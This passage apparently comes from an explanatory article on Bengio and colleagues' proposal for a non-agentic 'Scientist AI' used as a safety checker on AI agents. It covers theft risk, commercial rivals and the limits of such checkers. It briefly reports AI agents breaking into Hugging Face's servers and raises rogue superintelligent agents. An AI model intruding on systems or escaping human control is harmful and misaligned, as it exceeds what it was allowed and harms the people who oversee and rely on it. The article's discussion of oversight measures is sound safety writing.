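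Bengio and colleagues don't think technical measures alone can solve this problem, and they call for security, regulation and treaties. Compared with a commercial agent, a stolen Scientist AI would at least have no aims of its own, but the thief could still use it to harm people.

#### Rivals who build agents anyway

Companies are already selling agents, so a safe adviser could arrive too late or attract too few customers. Bengio and colleagues plan for this by working on short-term and long-term versions in parallel, so that some safety check is available whenever it is needed. They also hope countries will agree on limits more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits without agents.

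A company might well pay for a good checker, since it would be cheaper and faster than human reviewers. But a checker only restrains the agents whose owners install it. Hugging Face did not build or run the agents that broke into its servers, so nothing it installed on its own agents would have stopped them.

Bengio and colleagues therefore also propose using Scientist AI to help people find out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent safely. One reason they give for wanting such an agent is that humanity may need it to defend against a rogue one.
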